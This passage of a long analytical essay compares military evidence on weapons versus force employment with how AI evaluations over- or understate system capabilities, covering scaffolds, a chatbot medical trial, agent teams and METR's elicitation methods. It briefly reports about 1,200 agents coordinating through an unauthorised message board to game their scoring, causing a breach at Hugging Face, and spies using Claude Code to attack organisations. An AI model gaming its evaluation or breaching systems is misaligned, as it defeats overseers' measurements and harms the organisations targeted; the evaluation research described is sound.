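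The simulated Iraqis were also much better soldiers than the real ones. Biddle programmed only two of the real army's many errors, so removing them made the defence almost perfect. He says the real Republican Guard could not have achieved this result just by digging better holes and posting better lookouts. With their actual marksmanship, the Iraqis would have destroyed far fewer than 50 vehicles even from good positions.

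A later reconstruction shows that a model can match the battle for a different reason. In *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, Daniels and Petty (2012) simulated part of the battle in VR-Forces, a commercial program. Even after they corrected the weapons and visibility, the simulated Iraqis destroyed far too many American vehicles. Daniels and Petty got close to the real result only by cutting the hit probability of the Iraqi tank guns to 10% of its original value, and that of the lighter vehicles' guns to 25%. They admit that their only justification for these numbers was that the result matched history. The program's developers thought that the changes made up for the lack of a troop-quality setting.

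The visibility settings probably explain much of the difference between the two models. Daniels and Petty let both sides see up to 1,000 metres, so thermal sights gave the Americans no advantage in range. In Janus, the Americans could see much further than the Iraqis, and competent Iraqi gunners did little damage because they were usually killed before they had a target. Janus therefore reproduces the low American losses through better sights, while Daniels and Petty's model reproduces them through bad Iraqi shooting. Both factors were present in the real battle, and matching its outcome can't show how much each contributed.

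Biddle also had only one real battle to compare his simulations with. Janus is partly random, and his base case averaged two American losses, compared with one in the real battle. Daniels and Petty raise the possibility that the real result was unusual, and that the same forces meeting 30 times would not have produced it every time. The similar results at Medina Ridge and elsewhere make luck an unlikely explanation for the war as a whole, but they don't help estimate what would have happened if the Iraqis had fought well, because the Iraqis didn't fight well in any of those battles.

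## How far does the military evidence reach, and does it apply to AI?

Biddle's estimate of the interaction between weapons and skill comes from simulations of a single battle, so it can't show whether the way armies use their weapons generally matters more than the weapons themselves. Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) makes the broader argument that force employment has shaped land warfare since about 1900 more than either technology or numbers. It also argues that the same new technology can have opposite effects depending on how armies employ their forces.

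### The modern system

By 1914, machine guns and artillery could destroy almost any large body of troops that crossed open ground. Later weapons have mostly extended the distance at which this was possible. According to Biddle, armies had developed a set of techniques by 1918 to counter this firepower, which he calls the *modern system*. Soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and advance in small independent groups while others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together to make up for one another's weaknesses. On a larger scale, defenders arrange their forces in depth and hold some in reserve, while attackers concentrate at one point and accept having fewer troops elsewhere.

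These techniques depend on each other. A small group can't cross a field unless others suppress the defenders with fire, and that fire achieves little if nobody advances under it. The system also needs junior leaders who act without waiting for orders. Developing them is a political problem as well as a training problem, because a government that fears a coup may not want independent-minded officers.

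Biddle bases his idea of technology as a wedge on the modern system, since deadlier weapons do the most harm to armies that haven't mastered that system. If he is right, superior numbers should help only an army that can keep its troops alive long enough to use them. Anyone who judges armies by counting equipment should therefore overestimate well-equipped armies that use it badly, such as Iraq's in 1991, and underestimate poorly equipped armies that fight well, such as North Vietnam's. A weapon would also have no single effectiveness to measure, because it might work very well against troops in the open and disappoint against troops who hide.

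### Statistics from many wars

Grauer and Horowitz (2012), in *What Determines Military Victory?*, tested Biddle's theory by looking at who won battles they considered decisive. This kind of test may not clearly separate his explanation from its rivals, because the causes overlap.

Suppose that the side with better force employment wins 80% of wars, that wealth has no effect of its own, and that the side with better employment is also the richer side 90% of the time. Someone who always bets on the richer side will be right in

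0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of wars. In 50 wars, the two rules would disagree about only five. Even if the employment rule got all five right, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in 16. There have not been enough wars to separate causes that usually occur together.

Studying only who won also hides much of what Biddle wants to explain. The United States suffered fewer than 0.03 casualties for every casualty it inflicted in the Gulf War, and the Soviet Union suffered more than 5 in its war against Finland in 1939–40, yet both count as victories. Choosing decisive battles with hindsight also distorts the evidence by leaving out the long, indecisive fighting in which armies take many of their losses.

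Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, avoided the first problem by comparing how well each side fought, soldier for soldier. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more economically developed side consistently fought better. Once Beckley took development into account, culture and education no longer had a significant effect, and democracy seemed to make armies worse. These results challenge some explanations of why certain armies are skilled, but not the importance of skill. Beckley accepts that simple counts of troops and weapons are poor measures of military power, and argues that richer countries field more effective forces. Their equipment, training and organisation could all contribute.

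The data are also narrow. Beckley's battles and those in Biddle's statistics come from the same US Army dataset. Its 381 twentieth-century battles cover only 18 of the century's 46 interstate wars, and about 85% of those battles involve the United States, Israel or Germany.

Two other studies favour the traditional emphasis on size and strength. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout. It also found that leadership, morale and surprise continued to matter despite better weapons. These findings count against the idea that technology has replaced numbers, but much less against the idea that numbers and how they are used both matter.

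*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states, and found capability the strongest and most reliable. Biddle had earlier written that the standard measures of capability were "no better than coin flips" at predicting results. These claims are hard to reconcile, but such studies differ in which wars they include and how they measure strength. Small choices can matter a great deal. In the 2013 study, one finding about democracies depended on whether Israel counted as Western. The study did not test force employment, so it doesn't show whether force employment would have predicted victory better than the three factors it compared.

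Biddle doesn't claim that his own approach forecasts well either. He has called the record of predictions based on force employment "poor", according to The Dupuy Institute, a research group that studies historical combat. A forecaster can know that skill matters without knowing how skilled an army will be.

### France and Germany in 1940

In May 1940, Germany attacked France and the Low Countries with 2,445 tanks. The Allies had 4,204, according to the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, as cited by the history blog Chris Intel Corner (2013). That total includes 3,254 French tanks on the north-eastern front and 640 British ones, about half of them still on their way. Many German tanks were also weaker. The Panzer I had only two machine guns and the Panzer II a 20 mm gun, while many Allied tanks had guns of 37 mm or more. The Allies also had nearly twice as many artillery pieces. France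 still fell in about six weeks.

Organisation is part of the usual explanation. Germany concentrated its tanks far more than the Allies did. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history website, Germany put its tanks into ten panzer divisions while the Allies scattered theirs in small groups, but this exaggerates the contrast because France also had several armoured divisions.

A simple model of combat shows how concentration can outweigh numbers. Suppose that *G* German and *A* Allied tanks fight, and that each surviving tank destroys enemy tanks at the same rate *k*. Then

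d*G*/d*t* = −*kA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*kG*,

from which it follows that *G*² − *A*² stays constant during the battle. If all the tanks meet at once, the Allies win and have about 3,400 left. If the Germans instead meet the same Allied tanks in three equal groups, one after another, they finish with

√(2,445² − 3 × 1,401²) ≈ 300

tanks and the Allies with none. The tanks are identical in both cases, and only the arrangement has changed.

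These are Lanchester's equations, which military analysts have used for a century, but The Dupuy Institute notes that nobody has found good empirical support for them. They fit this campaign badly. In the model, the Germans lose more than 2,100 tanks, but they actually lost 839 in May and June, half of them Panzer I's and II's. The Allied armies mostly collapsed before the Germans had destroyed them tank by tank. Still, 839 was a third of the tanks Germany started with, so Germany did not win with light losses as the Coalition did in 1991.

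The 1940 campaign is also not a clean contest between good tactics and good equipment, because some of the equipment favoured Germany. By one common count, Germany had about 5,600 aircraft to the Allies' 2,900 or fewer. According to Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, German tanks also had radios, which the French largely lacked, and these gave the Germans a decisive advantage in fast-moving battles. The German general Heinz Guderian had ordered the radios to make coordinated movement possible, so an analyst could reasonably list them under either hardware or force employment.

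The plan also needed luck and a slow opponent. The day after his troops crossed the river Meuse, Guderian drove west at once and drew the rest of the army after him. Weapons and Warfare says the German High Command temporarily lost control of the battle, and quotes Frieser's judgement that the campaign in France was an improvised blitzkrieg that succeeded, while the invasion of Russia was a planned one that failed. In Russia, much the same army, using much the same methods, lost to an opponent with more space, more troops and time to recover.

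### Aircraft carriers between the wars

The Royal Navy led the world in carrier aviation at the end of the First World War, but the US Navy had overtaken it by the Second. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles's *American and British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919–1941* (1999) examines how this happened. In 1918 Britain had moved all its military aviation into the new Royal Air Force, which concentrated on using air power directly and left naval aviation short of money, as Naval Gazing's *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024) explains. The Royal Navy had also first wanted aircraft for scouting, and The Naval Review's *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* argues that this influenced British doctrine for the next 35 years. Meanwhile, American officers tested ideas in exercises and war games, and their superiors were fairly willing to listen.

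By 1940, American fleet carriers carried about twice as many aircraft as the similarly sized HMS Illustrious, which was designed for 36. The gap came partly from Britain's choice of an armoured hangar and partly from the American practice of parking aircraft on the flight deck. Organisation had again affected the result partly by changing the hardware, so a count of aircraft in 1940 would already have captured some of the effect of decisions made in the 1920s about how to use carriers.

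The British case is better evidence than the Japanese one that organisation matters, because Britain began with the lead in carriers and lost it in peacetime. Owen Daniels (2022) writes in the Lawfare article *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* that the American and Japanese navies both had leading carrier technology and that American methods of using it gave the US a decisive advantage. This gives American methods too much credit. Japan massed six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor before the US Navy fought that way, and the US then commissioned more than a dozen large carriers during the war, far more than Japan could match.

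### When new methods fail and hardware sets the limit

Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that new ways of fighting can also make an army worse, most often when a country has taken on more commitments than it has the resources to meet. Its officers then gamble on a radical new capability and cut old ones to free resources for it. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, describes what follows: the new capability can't do the job alone, the loss of the old ones leaves the force exposed, and units have to relearn older methods in combat. One of its three comparisons examines British and German armoured innovation between the wars, then follows both armies into the North African desert in 1940–42. Kuo's argument supports the view that how forces are used matters a great deal, but it counts against assuming that changing how they are used will help.

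Sometimes equipment decides a fight. The US Army wrongly expected that its tanks would not have to fight German tanks. According to War on the Rocks, one American army group lost about 4,000 tanks between D-Day and the end of the war, and the War Department admitted in 1945 that German Tigers and Panthers had "outmatched our Sherman tanks in direct combat". The department attributed the difference mainly to the two armies' ideas about armoured warfare. But once the Shermans were in Europe, no change of tactics could give them thicker armour. The Allies, who had far greater resources, still won.

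Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, looked for weapons that had changed warfare before anyone built new tactics around them. The Dupuy Institute reports that he found only strategic nuclear weapons, and that he thought it too early to know their full significance.

The war in Ukraine, where cheap drones destroy expensive tanks, has reopened the question of whether tanks are obsolete. Admiral and Drake (2025), in *Steel in the Storm*, argue that they are not. They concede that almost every army in recent wars, including those in Ukraine, Gaza and Nagorno-Karabakh, has struggled to use armour effectively, but say that critics have overlooked what armour is for. Admiral is a US Army general defending a branch that depends on tanks. Their argument is reasonable, but these wars can't settle it because they offer almost no examples of how tanks fare against drones when used well.

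According to the theory of force employment, drones should make poor concealment and dispersion more dangerous, because they extend the area in which an exposed vehicle can be found and hit. If armies that hide, disperse and coordinate well suffered almost as badly as armies that don't, that would be evidence against the theory.

### Which version of the claim survives?

The evidence doesn't show that, in general, how forces are used matters more than their hardware. Numbers still matter in the long statistical studies, Germany's methods failed in Russia, and nuclear weapons are hard to fit into the theory. Weapons and skill interact, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the result, and the question may have no general answer.

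In his 2005 review of *Military Power*, Kugler attributes a more modest claim to Biddle, that force employment plays as big a role as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology. Even "as big" is more precise than the data allow. The cases do support the view that the same equipment can produce very different results when different forces use it, and that an estimate based on equipment alone can be much too high or much too low.

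### Where AI is similar

The military evidence resembles the AI evidence most closely in its joint effects, where the value of one component depends on another. Naptime's tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo but greatly helped GPT-4 Turbo, much as superior numbers help only an army that can keep its soldiers alive. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes the same pattern in factories, which gained little efficiency when they merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which meant rebuilding the system of shafts and belts that had carried power from one central engine. Testing the motor in the old factory would have produced correct measurements but missed most of the efficiency gains it made possible.

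People also need time to discover good uses for a technology. Ding and Dafoe date the key electrical inventions to the 1870s and 1880s, but armies were still finding new applications between the world wars. Being first with one application was not enough. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904 but lacked the electrical industry to take full advantage of electricity. Its output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Daniels cites a remark by Andrew Marshall, a long-serving Pentagon strategist, that technology makes a military revolution possible, but the revolution comes only with new concepts of operation and often new organisations.

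Both works concern how armies adopt technology, and neither deals with testing models. Their timescales don't apply well to AI, since Glazunov and Brand overturned Meta's benchmark results in the same year Meta published them. Daniels also judged in December 2022 that AI was unlikely to transform warfare soon, partly because the systems of the time were brittle, and that part of the argument is now badly out of date.

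The third similarity is in how people make estimates. According to The Dupuy Institute's account of Biddle, combat modellers tend to treat force employment as a constant or leave it out, because they think they can't measure its effects. A benchmark that gives every model the same plain scaffold similarly holds use constant, though for a better reason, because this makes the models easier to compare. The comparison becomes misleading when someone reads it as a forecast of what users will achieve.

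### Where the comparison breaks down

An army may need years to learn the modern system, and some governments never accept its political consequences. A scaffold is a program that anyone with access can copy in seconds. When OpenAI published the two settings that improved its results on the ARC games, customers could turn them on that day. The gap between the best and worst users of a model can therefore close much faster than the gap between armies, and an assessment of what unskilled users can do may go out of date just as fast. Some skills remain hard to copy, such as choosing worthwhile tasks, recognising bad answers and reorganising work. Ding and Dafoe's argument about trained people and supporting industries probably applies better to companies that adopt AI than to the scaffolds themselves.

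Unlike tanks, models can also learn some of the skills their users would otherwise supply. Developers now train them to call tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 came up with its own way of searching a program's history for flaws after its first two methods failed. In military terms, the weapon now supplies some of its own force employment. The German radios are a faint parallel because they were built to serve a doctrine, but they did not produce new tactics. As developers train more of this skill into models, a test with a simple scaffold should capture more of what a system can do.

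A battle also differs from a mathematical problem in having an opponent, who can adapt or make mistakes. At 73 Easting, the Americans' weapons achieved so much because the Iraqis made particular mistakes. The military evidence is thus a poor guide to AI in mathematics or ordinary programming. It is more relevant to hacking, fraud and persuasion, where somebody may resist. The spies who used Claude Code attacked about 30 organisations and broke into only a handful, which differences in the targets' defences may partly explain. For such tasks, the function for effective capability must also include the defender's skill as an input.

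Researchers can also measure interactions in AI directly, by running two models in two scaffolds hundreds of times. Military historians can't refight 1940 with the two sides' doctrines swapped, and even armies that test new weapons with ordinary units do so only in exercises. Where AI researchers have made such comparisons, the strong military claim often fails. In Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench, the model (the "hardware") mattered far more than the scaffold. The military evidence is a reason to look for interactions in AI systems, but only tests of those systems can show how large the interactions are.

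## When do tests of the parts overstate the whole?

In most of the AI cases so far, from Naptime to the Navier–Stokes proof, a system did more than a test of its model suggested. For everyday work, the opposite error, where tests of the model overstate what the system can do, is at least as well documented. Some of the evidence comes from settings closer to real use than benchmarks, including a randomised trial with 1,298 people and code reviews by the software's maintainers.

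### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified scores a code change by running unit tests. In a real project, maintainers also decide whether to merge the change into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes by AI agents. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

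The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing. With this correction, the agents' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, rather than 35. The maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

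Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases the change passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Newer Claude models made fewer serious mistakes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and failed only on quality.

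METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. A fairer comparison would use people's first drafts. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study is strong evidence that the benchmark score overstated what a maintainer would get from one unattended run, but it gives much less evidence about what an agent could produce with a maintainer's comments.

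Benchmark scores can be wrong for other reasons too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which inflates scores because models have trained on its material. OpenAI also points out elsewhere that tests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where only 1 of 27 issues had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

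Results from a working project look better. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days they contributed, individual contributors merged work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated those hours, and people who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one.

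### Patients with a chatbot

The best evidence about users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. The researchers gave each British participant a description of a medical problem to imagine having at home, then asked them to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

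Given the full description of each case, the three models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

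The recorded conversations show where the answers went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

More than a quarter of the models' success was lost before they had named the condition. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 participants supplied more later. About half of the remaining success was lost when participants wrote their answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

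The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users. The models working alone received a description written by doctors that contained every relevant fact, which no patient can provide. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act as patients, and someone frightened by a real headache might ask more questions. But neither point explains why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users identified it. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

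The trial ran in autumn 2024 with models that are now very old, so its results may not apply to current ones. One of the researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But most of that evidence is about mistakes the models make themselves, which doesn't show how much worse current models do when patients use them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes understated the urgency.

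A newer trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but no results seem to have appeared yet. According to Veeva's listing, it compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone, and with doctors.

Systems designed for patients have had better results. Xi (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study in which a symptom checker made patients less uncertain and their use of health care more appropriate. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes another study, in which the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to up to six. That study had no comparison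 group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

The Google chatbot's task was to take the history, while the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of how much history-taking matters. In 66 of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone agreed with the final one.

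### Right once and right every time

A single component can also look better in a test than in use, because most tests report its average success rate, while many uses need it to succeed every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

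The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers counted a family of question variants as correct only if the model got every variant right on all four runs. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this measure, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

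Passing a family takes 16 correct answers. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would pass only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the families. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster. A leading model gets most families right every time and has trouble with a few. That would be convenient if users could tell which ones, but the researchers chose questions on which a failure would surprise people.

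The contrast is sharpest among weaker models. In a representative group of 12, every model scored at least 98.5% when one success in four tries was enough, but scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when the models had to be consistent. Reporting the best of several attempts would therefore make the least reliable of these models look almost as good as the most reliable.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses and these failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Problems with seeing account for 73% of the wrong answers. The models also worked without tools, and an agent that could enlarge part of a picture might make fewer mistakes.

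### Teams that lose track of the whole

A team of agents can be unreliable even when each agent is reliable on its own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed.

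In each team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models dropped 12 to 17 points. An evaluator therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's, or from the same model's teamwork on the other task.

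The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on that task, but much less on the recommender task. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours. It had to support each label with a quotation, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels.

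Several natural remedies did not reliably work, including a group chat and having agents review each other's code, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams came close to the single agent's safety score on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the recommender. The safety lead seems to have worked by restoring the testing and fixing. The specification had little effect on those behaviours and probably made each coder more cautious.

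These results are more about a team's priorities than its competence. A team whose program caught fewer cases also spent less, so a client who cared only about cost would have preferred it. The single-agent test overstated how safely the team would behave, but not how well it could write software.

Human organisations create similar difficulties. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who has to work out some colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict and others may be confidential. A benchmark would normally put all the facts in the prompt and test only the calculation.

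Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23%, claim to cover any of six features of organisational work, such as scattered information or divided authority. Almost none of the benchmarks cover working with colleagues. The count shows that evaluators rarely test these conditions, but it doesn't measure how much worse agents perform under them. Agents may even have an advantage in parts of the merger example, since they can read every document in minutes.

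### Why an added part can make things worse

Each person or agent that joins a system adds a handover, where information can get lost, and a decision about whose answer to use. The patients didn't know which symptoms to mention, the coding agents had no way to ask what the maintainers wanted, and no coder's module covered the safety of the whole program. A test of one part usually supplies everything that part needs, so it misses the losses from handovers, which multiply over a long chain of steps.

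There is also a reason why strong components are easy to spoil. Suppose that a component is right with probability *p*, and that whoever uses its answer corrects a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *g* of the right ones. The pair is then right with probability

*p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*,

which is greater than *p* only if

*f* / *g* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

If the component is right half the time, its partner improves the result by correcting a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. If the component is right 95% of the time, as the chatbots were with the full description, the share corrected must be more than 19 times the share spoiled. Few people could do that, which may be why GPT-4 diagnosed better alone than doctors did with its help. As models improve, people working with them will more often score lower than the model alone, even if they still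 score higher than people working alone.

### What predicts a gain or a loss?

The best-supported condition is a good verifier. A proof checker, for example, brings *g* close to zero because it rejects an invalid proof offered in place of a valid one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that agents do best in software, where errors show up quickly. Agents struggle more in law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner, and in long-range planning, where nobody can check whether a plan was the best one. But a verifier catches only the faults it checks for, and many of the changes that METR's maintainers rejected had faults that unit tests don't cover.

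Practice probably helps too, although its effect is hard to separate from that of better models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while newer ones appear to speed them up, but by then the programmers had also spent more time learning to use AI. METR now considers such trials unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to save them a lot of time. The true gain was therefore probably larger than METR measured.

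The evidence that clear roles help comes mainly from the sepsis and recommender teams, all of which ran on Claude models. The trials with doctors also support this, since GPT-4 helped doctors more when the procedure gave doctor and model separate jobs. No experiment has varied the verifier, the users' experience and the division of roles together, so it is unclear how much one can compensate for the lack of another.

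### Best-case and typical performance

How much these losses matter depends on what an evaluator wants to know. Suppose that a success is worth *v* and a failure that nobody catches costs *c*. Using the system without checking its work pays only if its success rate is above

*c* / (*c* + *v*).

If a failure loses ten times what a success gains, the break-even threshold is a 91% success rate. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam all exceed that on a single try, but their average for consistent answers does not. A hospital or payroll department therefore needs to know how the system typically performs with its own staff and how bad the worst cases are. For a fraudster whose failed messages cost almost nothing, the threshold is near zero, so a model too unreliable for the hospital may be good enough.

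Misuse also depends on the most capable users rather than the average one. Most participants in the Oxford trial got little from their chatbots, but a few steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes. If one person in a hundred can get dangerous help from a model, an average over all users will make the model look almost harmless, even though millions of people may already have access to it. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore test with skilled users, good tools and many attempts.

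Typical performance still matters for some kinds of misuse. An attacker who has only one chance, or who can't tell a real success from an invented one, needs reliability as much as a hospital does. The spies who used Claude Code, for instance, had to check its claims. The best case can also matter for legitimate work. A mathematician with a proof checker can ignore any number of failed proofs and keep the one that passes.

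Ordinary teamwork is an equally poor guide to the worst a group of agents might do. The Claude teams often failed to coordinate on safety when nobody was in charge of it. But Barres and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents organised themselves through an unauthorised message board to try to game their scoring. This led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

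## How can evaluators test for capabilities that come from use?

An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to show that nobody likely to misuse the model could draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current tests can't establish this. Tests can prove that a model has a capability, but failing them doesn't put an upper limit on what the model can do. For example, a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still complete the whole task if it picks up the missing skills from its prompt.

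Even for the setup tested, repeated failures don't rule out success. If a model fails 100 independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% would fail all 100 runs about 74% of the time. But an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts with that model and reliably check the results would have about a 95% chance of finding a success.

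Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse. Evaluators need only rule out what attackers could achieve, so they have to be better than attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities. They can gain this advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. They lose much of it if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or somebody steals them. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a government with large resources and secret expertise. They can't make this comparison for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator has found.

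Barnett and Thiergart also say that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That depends on how good the search was. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that attackers could draw out a capability, and that evaluators would find it with probability *q* if so. After an unsuccessful search, the chance is

(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*),

which is 33% if *q* is 0.5 but only 5% if *q* is 0.95. The difficulty is that nobody knows *q*.

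One way to estimate *q* is to hide abilities in a model and see whether the evaluators find them. METR suggested such a test in its 2024 elicitation guidelines, using a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If a team found all ten of ten hidden abilities, it could be 95% confident that *q* is at least 0.74, which would make the chance in the example at most 21%. This assumes that real abilities are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for a capability that depends on a tool nobody has thought of.

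### How to search

METR's guidelines, from March 2024, describe what a thorough search involves. The evaluator first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. The evaluator then runs the model on practice tasks, reads the failures and sorts them into three groups:

- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds.
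- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

Evaluators try to reduce spurious failures, real failures, and tradeoffs on the practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. On the test tasks, they may still repair spurious failures or count them as successes, but they leave real failures alone. They can treat tradeoffs either way, provided they have dealt with the main ones on the practice tasks. Separate test tasks expose scaffolds that suit only the practice tasks, like the one that helped Opus 4.6 on a single ARC game.

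How evaluators treat refusals matters for studies like that of Xie and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful sequence. An evaluator following METR's guidelines would have to remove any refusals before drawing a conclusion about ability. Evaluators must also give the model good tools, which sorting failures can't replace. Without tools, Claude Fable 5's mistake on the accounting question would count as a real failure because the model lacked a fact specific to that task, yet internet access was enough to fix it.

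METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet used them in a full evaluation, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as described. But a written procedure can at least prevent simple omissions. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the model's capabilities was low.

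The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now uses a checklist for its elicitation experiments. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leaks of test material. They also report techniques that failed, so colleagues don't repeat the work. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Evaluators therefore have good reason to try several scaffolds with each model instead of relying on the one that worked last time. They should also raise the token budget until the score stops rising. In AISI's hacking experiments, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens.

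### A plan with eight cells

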